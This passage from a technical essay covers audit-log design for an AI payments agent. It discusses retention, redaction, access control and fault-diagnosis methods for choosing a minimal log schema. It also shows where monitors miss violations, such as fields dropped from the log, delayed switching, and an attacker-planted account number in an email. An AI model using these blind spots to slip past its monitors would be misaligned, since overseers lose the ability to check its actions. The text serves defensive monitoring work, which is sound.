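Storage is a weaker objection. An agent that makes 1,000 runs a day and reads 20 emails of 50 kilobytes in each run would add a gigabyte a day to the log, or about 365 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Chan and colleagues also count the resources and expertise needed to analyze detailed logs as a cost, and this could easily exceed the cost of the disk.

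### Deleting entries sooner

The simplest response to these concerns is to delete the log sooner. A live monitor for Requirement B can delete its record of an approval after 24 hours, because the approval can no longer make any payment compliant. An auditor needs the record for longer, since a supplier may dispute a payment months later. The slow harms that Chan and colleagues describe would require keeping records even longer. Kasselman and colleagues leave the retention period to each company.

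Deleting some entries earlier than others can also produce false violations. Suppose the agent's software keeps payment records for a year, while the authorization server deletes approvals after 90 days. On day 200, the auditor finds a payment from day 50 and no approval for it. A monitor that treats the log as complete would report a violation of Requirement A for this and every other payment whose approval has been deleted. To avoid this, the company should delete all the entries about a run at the same time and record the deletion. It also has to save a snapshot of the permissions before it deletes records of old permission changes, or it will lose the starting state for Requirement C.

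### Restricting who can read what

The company could instead keep the log and control access to it. Chan and colleagues distinguish the amount of detail a reader gets from the number of records. For the payments agent, the level of detail has the following effects.

| What the auditor can read | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Totals, such as 40 payments and 38 approvals | Very little, because one approval can cover two identical payments and an approval may be for a payment nobody made |
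| Entries with consistent codes in place of names and values | The same as the original entries for all six requirements, if each person has one code across all accounts |
| The original entries | The same, and the auditor also learns whom to ask about a violation |

Differential privacy can protect totals by adding random noise, so that a total reveals very little about any one record. It would suit a regulator who wants to know roughly how many payments agents make, but not an auditor looking for a single unapproved payment, because the noise is designed to hide the difference one record makes.

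Limiting the number of records has the same effect as losing entries. The entries about payment 17 may be enough to show that Dana approved her own request, but not that the whole run complied with Requirement E. A company could let the auditor search for all approvals and payments but not read the inbox. Chan and colleagues also suggest letting a third party decide when an investigator can see names.

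Shi and DiFranzo argue that different people should get different views of the same record. A developer may need the full sequence of calls, while a passenger whose booking an agent cancelled may need to see only the cancellation, the authority behind it, the organization responsible and a way to have it corrected. Shi and DiFranzo want all the views tied to the same action identifier and source record. Otherwise, an operator could give the passenger a summary that leaves out the evidence needed to challenge the decision.

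Access rules don't reduce the amount of data stored, though. They don't stop a thief who copies the disk or an administrator who ignores them, and a government may be able to order the company to hand over the original entries.

### Redacting entries

Redaction removes sensitive content before the software stores an entry. For Requirement F, the log has to keep the payee and account number from each vendor lookup, but it can omit the contents of the inbox. The monitor can still detect a payment to an account number that an attacker planted in an email, but the log won't show which email the number came from or which other runs read that email.

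Redaction can also cause errors if the software replaces every supplier's name with the same word, such as "[REDACTED]". An approval for Acme and a payment to Brandt then seem to have the same payee, and a monitor that treats matching text as the same payee would wrongly report that Requirement A is satisfied. Keyed hashes avoid this error but prevent most comparisons other than equality. Redaction also works badly for free text. When a user gives approval in a chat message, the same sentence may contain personal details, and redacting it would remove the approval.

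Zhao would apply a similar limit to the second writer, whose record should keep only the fields the decision rule needs. This protects the suppliers and employees, but it means someone has to know the rule before recording starts.

### Keeping only the verdict

The most private option is to let a monitor read each event, update its verdicts and discard the data. For the payments agent, the company would store one short entry per run, stating which of Requirements A to F the run satisfied. This option combines the real-time monitoring that Chan and colleagues describe with a minimal log.

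The stored verdicts are themselves a log, so the company can use them to check a new requirement on every run only if runs with the same verdicts either all satisfy it or all violate it. This is rarely true of a requirement that nobody anticipated. Suppose the company shortens the limit in Requirement B from 24 hours to 12. In one old run the approval was two hours old when the agent paid, and in another it was 20 hours old. Both runs satisfied all six original requirements, so their verdicts are the same, but only the first meets the new limit. The verdicts also don't show whether the agent ever paid more than 10,000 euros, or paid a supplier that has since turned out to be fraudulent.

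Storing a measurement instead of a verdict sometimes helps. If the monitor records how old the latest matching approval was at the time of each payment, the auditor can later apply any maximum age. This takes one number per payment and reveals no names, but the auditor can use it only to answer questions about the age of approvals.

Discarding the data also makes the monitor's mistakes permanent. Kekatos and colleagues could correct their error with the Slack calls only because they still had the runs. An outside auditor would have to trust the company's monitor completely. If the bank's records arrived a week later, they could not resolve an inconclusive verdict unless the monitor had kept the conditions that were still open, as in the method of Garg and colleagues.

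Stored logs can also help people develop new monitoring rules. Chan and colleagues expect people to find new kinds of behavior in the logs and then update the real-time monitor to detect them, which is impossible if the monitor has discarded all its data.

A company could compromise by keeping full entries for 90 days. After that, it would keep only the verdicts, plus the full entries for any run that violated a requirement or had an inconclusive verdict on one. It could then test a new requirement on all runs from the last 90 days. For older runs, it would have full entries only for those with a violation or an inconclusive verdict under the old requirements, and these may not be the runs that violate the new one.

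## Choosing the smallest log that suffices

A schema suffices when all runs with the same log get the same verdict, but a designer can't compare every pair of possible runs by hand. Research on fault diagnosis offers a faster way to check. Engineers in that field work out which sensors a machine needs so that an observer can always detect a fault, and they test a set of sensors by running two copies of a model of the machine.

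### The two-copy test

Cassez and Tripakis, in *Fault Diagnosis with Static and Dynamic Observers*, model a machine as an automaton whose observer sees some events but never the fault itself. To test whether a set of sensors is enough to detect the fault, they run two copies of the automaton together. An event that the observer sees must happen in both copies at once, while any other event happens in one copy as the other waits, so the copies always look the same to the observer. The sensors are not enough if one copy can have the fault and then keep running forever while the other never has it.

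The same test works for logs, with recorded events in place of sensors. It is simpler for finished runs, because the designer only has to look for a reachable pair of final states where one copy has satisfied the requirement and the other has violated it.

Suppose a payments agent handles a single invoice, so payees and amounts don't matter, and the following model describes everything it can do.

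| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | read | 1 |
| 1 | approve | 2 |
| 2 | pay | 3 |
| 3 | notify | 4 (end, Requirement A satisfied) |
| 1 | pay | 5 |
| 5 | approve | 6 |
| 6 | notify | 7 (end, Requirement A violated) |

If the log records only payments, the two copies can move as follows.

| Step | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Each copy reads the inbox | 1 | 1 |
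| Copy 1 gets an approval | 2 | 1 |
| Both copies pay | 3 | 5 |
| Copy 2 gets an approval | 3 | 6 |
| Each copy notifies the user | 4 | 7 |

The copies have produced the same log and ended with different verdicts, so recording payments alone is not enough. Recording approvals alone fails in the same way. If the log records both, the copies must take the same event in state 1, and they follow the same path from then on. Approvals and payments together suffice, so the log can omit the other two event types.

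The model has eight states, so there are at most 64 pairs to check. In general, the test's running time grows with the square of the model's size.

Sometimes the log needs to show that an event happened but not which event it was. Suppose the agent can pay by transfer or by cheque, and a rule forbids using both for one invoice. The agent either makes a transfer, sends a cheque, or makes a transfer and then sends a cheque. If the log records only transfers, a transfer alone looks the same as a transfer followed by a cheque. If it records only cheques, a cheque alone looks the same as both. But a log with an unnamed entry for each payment is enough, because two entries mean a violation. Cassez and Tripakis call such a scheme a mask. A mask would not help with the model in the table, where every run would leave one unnamed entry for the approval and one for the payment.

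Which log suffices can also depend on how soon the monitor must report. Suppose an agent that breaks the rule always makes a second transfer after the cheque. An auditor could then detect the violation from a log of transfers alone, but a live monitor that has to report it before the second transfer also needs the log to include cheques.

### The cost of finding the smallest set

Testing whether one set of event types suffices is fast, but finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Cassez and Tripakis give a short proof using graphs, which can be pictured as networks of people. They build a machine with one event for each person. For every two people who don't know each other, the machine can have a fault followed by those two people's events. It can also do nothing. An observer that ignored both events couldn't distinguish the faulty run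 from the run where nothing happens. The observer can therefore ignore a group of events only if all the people in the group know each other, and finding the largest such group is a well-known hard problem.

This matters little for a small system. Ten event types give 1,024 possible sets, and a computer can test them all if the model is small. Choosing fields takes longer, since 30 separate choices to keep or drop a field give about a billion schemas.

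Requirement B also needs a model with clocks. Cassez (2010), in *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems*, shows that finding the smallest set is then PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as NP-complete. Even testing a single set is that hard with clocks.

One way to reduce a full log is to repeatedly remove the most expensive item it can do without. Nothing more can be removed from the final log, but a cheaper log that suffices may exist. In *The Minimal Cost Algorithm for off-line Diagnosability of Discrete Event Systems*, Fan gives an example with five items that cost 13, 9, 7, 5 and 2. For the payments agent, these items could be the following fields.

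| Field | Cost |
|---|---|
| Full text of the inbox | 13 |
| Grant identifier | 9 |
| Payee | 7 |
| Amount | 5 |
| Event type | 2 |

Suppose the payment server records a grant identifier only when an earlier grant matches the payee and the amount. Then the grant identifier and the event type suffice for Requirement A, with a total weight of 11. The payee, amount and event type also suffice, with a total weight of 14. The shortcut removes the inbox text and then the grant identifier. It can't remove anything else, so it ends with the log of weight 14.

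Fan also shows how to shorten an exact search. If removing an item from the full log makes the log insufficient, every sufficient log contains that item. Here only the event type meets this condition, so the search can keep it and consider only the other four fields.

### Recording an event only when it matters

The set of recorded events can change during a run. Under Requirement C, payments matter only while the permission is withdrawn, so the software could record only withdrawals while the permission is in force. After a withdrawal it would record payments and restorations, and after a restoration it would return to recording only withdrawals. A finished run then violates Requirement C exactly when the log contains a payment.

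Cassez and Tripakis call this a dynamic observer. Their example has the same structure as the small model above, where the software could record only approvals until one occurs and only payments afterwards. The run satisfies Requirement A if a payment follows the approval and violates it otherwise. The software needs to monitor at most one event type at a time, instead of the two that a fixed set requires.

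A clock can further reduce what must be recorded. In an example from Cassez, the observer must watch for two events after the first one, but if it measures how long the first one took to occur, it needs to watch for only one of them. For Requirement D with a one-hour deadline, the software could start recording notifications when a payment fails and stop an hour later.

Testing a given dynamic observer takes polynomial time, but finding the best one is much harder. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (Cassez and Tripakis, 2010) treats the search as a game. One player chooses which events to watch, and the other chooses which events occur, trying to produce a run with a fault and a run without one that look the same. Every winning strategy for the first player is a working observer, and the best one watches the fewest event types on average in the worst run. The paper proves an upper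 bound on the search time that is doubly exponential in the number of event types. With ten event types, the bound contains the factor $2^{2^{10}}$, which has 309 digits, so a designer would do better to write the switching rule by hand and then test it.

Dynamic recording also has a practical risk, because the theory assumes that the observer switches immediately. If a withdrawal reaches the software three seconds late, the software doesn't record a payment made in those three seconds, and the log wrongly shows the run as compliant. The saving may also be small when a company checks several requirements, because checking Requirement A means recording every payment, whether or not the permission is in force.

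### Choosing fields within entries

The search is simpler when every event already gets an entry and the designer only has to choose the fields. Two runs with the same number of entries then line up, and the designer can compare the first entry of one run with the first entry of the other, and so on. For two runs $r$ and $r'$, let

$$D(r,r')=\{f : \text{field } f \text{ differs in at least one pair of matching entries}\}.$$

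A schema suffices if it includes at least one field from $D(r,r')$ for every two runs $r$ and $r'$ that have the same number of entries but different verdicts. Runs with different numbers of entries already have different logs. The next table shows four pairs of runs with the same number of entries but different verdicts. Approvals contain a payee and an amount, payments also contain an account number, and Acme's account is 111.

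| Satisfied | Violated | Fields that differ |
|---|---|---|
| approve(Acme, 500), pay(Acme, 500, 111) | approve(Acme, 500), pay(Brandt, 500, 222) | payee, account |
| approve(Acme, 500), pay(Acme, 500, 111) | approve(Acme, 300), pay(Acme, 500, 111) | amount |
| The register returns 111 for Acme, then pay(Acme, 500, 111) | The register returns 111 for Acme, then pay(Acme, 500, 222) | account |
| approve(Acme, 500), pay(Acme, 500, 111) | approve(Brandt, 500), pay(Acme, 500, 111) | payee |

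A schema with only the amount and the account would be enough for the first three pairs. The last pair also requires the payee, because an approval doesn't contain an account number. A designer who hadn't thought of the last pair would have dropped the payee, so an incomplete list of pairs can produce a schema that lacks a needed field.

This method doesn't work for choosing event types. The runs "approve, pay" and "pay, approve" differ in where both events occur, but recording only one of the events doesn't distinguish the runs. If the software records only payments, dropping the approval entry also removes the payment's original position, so both logs contain a single payment entry. The designer therefore has to test whole sets of event types, as the two-copy test does.

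Numbering the events before dropping any can restore the alignment. In the small model, the payment is event 3 in the compliant run and event 2 in the other, so a log of numbered payments would suffice. But this stops working if the agent might read its inbox twice.

### Nobody has a full model of the agent

All these methods need a model of everything the system can do. Cassez and Tripakis assume that the machine's behavior is known, including what it does after a fault. Nobody has such a model of a language-model agent. The agent's next call can depend on every word in its context, including text written by an attacker, and a new model version may behave differently.

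One missing run is enough to make the result wrong. The small model omits two plausible runs, one in which the agent pays and never gets an approval and one in which it stops without paying. The switching rule that records payments only after an approval produces an empty log for both, although the first violates Requirement A and the second satisfies it. The rule passed the test only because the model omitted these runs.

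A company could learn a model from recorded runs, but those runs might not include the attacks that matter most. Modeling the ordinary software around the agent, such as a server that rejects expired tokens, is safer. The log should still record enough to show when that software fails.

### A cautious rule

Without a model of the agent, the designer can assume that any sequence of events, with any arguments, is possible. The log should then contain the following.

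- Every event type that the formula mentions, in the order in which the events happened
- Every argument that the formula mentions
- Identifiers that link entries, such as an answer to its lookup
- Times, if the formula has a time limit
- The state at the start of the run, if the formula depends on earlier changes, and a marker for the end

This log suffices for each of the six requirements because their truth depends only on the events it records. Adding or removing an inbox read can't change any of the verdicts. The rule needs an adjustment for formulas that require one event to come immediately after another. Any event in between can change whether such a formula holds, so every event needs at least an unnamed entry.

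A log that follows the rule can contain more than a company needs, such as payee fields that would be redundant if each supplier had exactly one account.

Nian and colleagues list limiting the schema to the policies in force as one way to make audit records less intrusive and reduce their overhead. The cautious rule produces such a schema. The level of detail needed also depends on the risk. Wang and colleagues suggest that high-stakes tool use may need provenance for individual parameters, while a low-risk system that answers questions from documents may only need to link its claims to sources afterwards.

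### The log for Requirements A to F

Applying the rule to the six requirements gives the schema below. Every entry also includes the run, the writer, the writer's sequence number, the time and the event type.

| Event type | Further fields | Writer | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | agent, permission | supervisor program, using the permission server's data | C |
| request | request, person | system where people sign in | E |
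| lookup | call, payee | vendor register's server | F |
| answer | call, account | vendor register's server | F |
| approve | request, person, payee, amount | authorization server | A, B, E |
| withdraw, restore | agent | permission server | C |
| pay | payee, amount, account | payment server | A, B, C, F |
| result | payment, result | payment server | D |
| notify | payment | message server | D |
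| end | last sequence number of each writer | supervisor program | all six |

An approval entry could look like this.

```json
{"run": "r204", "writer": "authorization-server", "number": 12,
 "time": "2026-10-05T16:00:03.120Z", "type": "approve",
 "request": "q88", "person": "u41", "payee": "k7", "amount": 500}
```

The log identifies the person and the payee by codes. In production, Bindschaedler and colleagues would add a signature or token that binds the approver's identity to the specific action, so that the agent's software can't invent the entry. The payment server's entries need to be compared with the bank's records, which also show whether a payment that timed out went through.

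The schema omits the inbox, so the log leaves out the most sensitive text the agent reads. It also omits payment numbers from approvals and payments, because Requirements A and B match them by payee and amount. Most companies would probably add the number anyway, since anyone investigating a violation will want to know which payment to look at.

This schema gives each event type its own fields, with at most nine per entry, whereas the schema from Kekatos and colleagues uses the same twelve fields for every event.

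### A run with each field removed

The following run satisfies all six requirements.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 15:40 | The run starts with the payment permission in force |
| 15:41 | Dana makes request q88 |
| 15:42 | Erik makes request q89 |
| 15:43 | The agent looks up Acme (call c1) and Brandt (call c2) |
| 15:43 | The register answers c2 with account 222, then c1 with account 111 |
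| 16:00 | Erik approves 500 euros for Acme under request q88 |
| 18:00 | The administrator withdraws the permission |
| Tuesday 08:00 | The administrator restores it |
| 09:00 | The agent pays Acme 500 euros at account 111 |
| 09:01 | The payment server reports that this payment, number 17, failed |
| 09:02 | The agent notifies the user about payment 17 |
| 09:03 | The run ends |

Each of the following changes to the run creates a violation.

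| Violation | What changes | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | Erik approves 500 euros for Brandt | A, B |
| Wrong amount | Erik approves 300 euros for Acme | A, B |
| Expired approval | The agent pays at 17:00 on Tuesday | B |
| Late restoration | The administrator restores the permission after the payment | C |
| Earlier withdrawal | The permission is already withdrawn at the start, and nobody changes it | C |
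| Wrong notification | The agent notifies the user about payment 16 | D |
| Self-approval | Dana approves the payment | E |
| Wrong account | The agent pays Acme at account 222 | F |

The full log is enough to show that the original run satisfies all six requirements and to identify every violation. The next table shows the effect of removing one item from every entry. It assumes that any run is possible, that the reduced entries are true, and that no entries are missing.

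| Removed | Original run: inconclusive on | Violations that become inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none |
| payee | A, B, F | wrong payee, wrong account |
| amount | A, B | wrong amount |
| time, with the order kept | B | expired approval |
| time and order | A, B, C, D, F | expired approval, late restoration |
| person | E | self-approval |
| request | E | self-approval |
| call | F | wrong account |
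| account | F | wrong account |
| payment | D | wrong notification |
| result | none | wrong notification |
| withdraw and restore entries | C | late restoration, earlier withdrawal |
| starting permission | none | earlier withdrawal |
| event type | C | late restoration |
| end marker | all six | wrong notification |

The original run can still be checked correctly without the result or the starting permission. The agent notified the user, so Requirement D holds whether or not payment 17 failed. The administrator restored the permission before the payment, so the permission at the start doesn't matter for Requirement C. A company that tested only this run would conclude that it could drop both fields, and would then miss two of the violations.

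An auditor who knows the schema can identify every event type from its fields alone, except withdrawals and restorations, which have the same fields. The event type label is still worth keeping, because a new type could have the same fields as an old one.

A checker can still detect self-approval without knowing the order of the entries, because Dana's approval contains the identifier of her request, which didn't exist before she made the request.

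### The deletion test before deployment

A company should run this test on its own log before it deploys the agent. A script can take the model's place and make the calls for a compliant run and for each violation, using test versions of the bank and the other servers. The test entries should pass through the same export, redaction and storage as real ones, since any of these steps may drop a field.

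In the simplest version of the test, the company prepares two runs for each field that have different verdicts and differ only in that field, such as an approval for 500 euros and one for 300. It then removes the field from both logs and compares them, ignoring the run identifiers and clock times that differ for unrelated reasons. If the logs now match, the schema needs that field. This is the two-copy test applied to chosen runs, so it needs no model of the agent. But it can't prove that a schema suffices, because the company may not have thought of a pair that would show it doesn't.

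An ordinary checker can give misleading results on the reduced logs. According to Elkoussy and Perez, a predicate in AgentLTL is false if it depends on an undefined value. If the log no longer identifies the requester, the condition "the approver made this request" would therefore evaluate to false. A checker using a version of Requirement E written with such a predicate would then report that Dana's self-approval complied, when the correct verdict is inconclusive.

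The table leaves out the run, agent, writer and sequence number. To test those fields, the company needs runs that share a log and runs with lost entries. It can start two agents at the same time, stop a process in the middle of a payment, and delete an approval from the stored log to check that the verdict becomes inconclusive.

### When a seventh requirement arrives

A new requirement can be checked on old runs only if their logs happen to contain the information needed. Suppose the company decides that each approval may cover only one payment. The auditor can check this with the existing log by counting, at every payment, the payments and approvals so far for that payee and amount. The run complies if there are never more payments than approvals.

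Suppose the company instead wants to make sure the agent never pays the same invoice twice. The log has no invoice number, so two payments of 500 euros to Acme could be for the same invoice or for different ones. If the agent always pays invoices in full, a duplicate must have the same payee and amount as the original. The auditor can clear every payment whose combination of payee and amount occurs only once in the whole log, but the verdict on the others remains inconclusive.

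Nian and colleagues are right that later analysis can't restore a field that left no trace, but a trace may survive outside the log. The invoice number might appear in the reference text of the bank transfer or in an email still in the inbox. The auditor would have to link it to the right payment, which is much easier if the payment entries contain a payment number.

For future runs, the company should write the new requirement as a formula, apply the cautious rule to it and add whatever the schema lacks, which here is an invoice number in every payment entry. It should then repeat the deletion test with a duplicate payment as a new seeded violation, and give the schema a new version number. Without a version number, an auditor who finds no invoice number in an old entry can't tell whether the payment had no invoice or the software didn't yet record invoice numbers.
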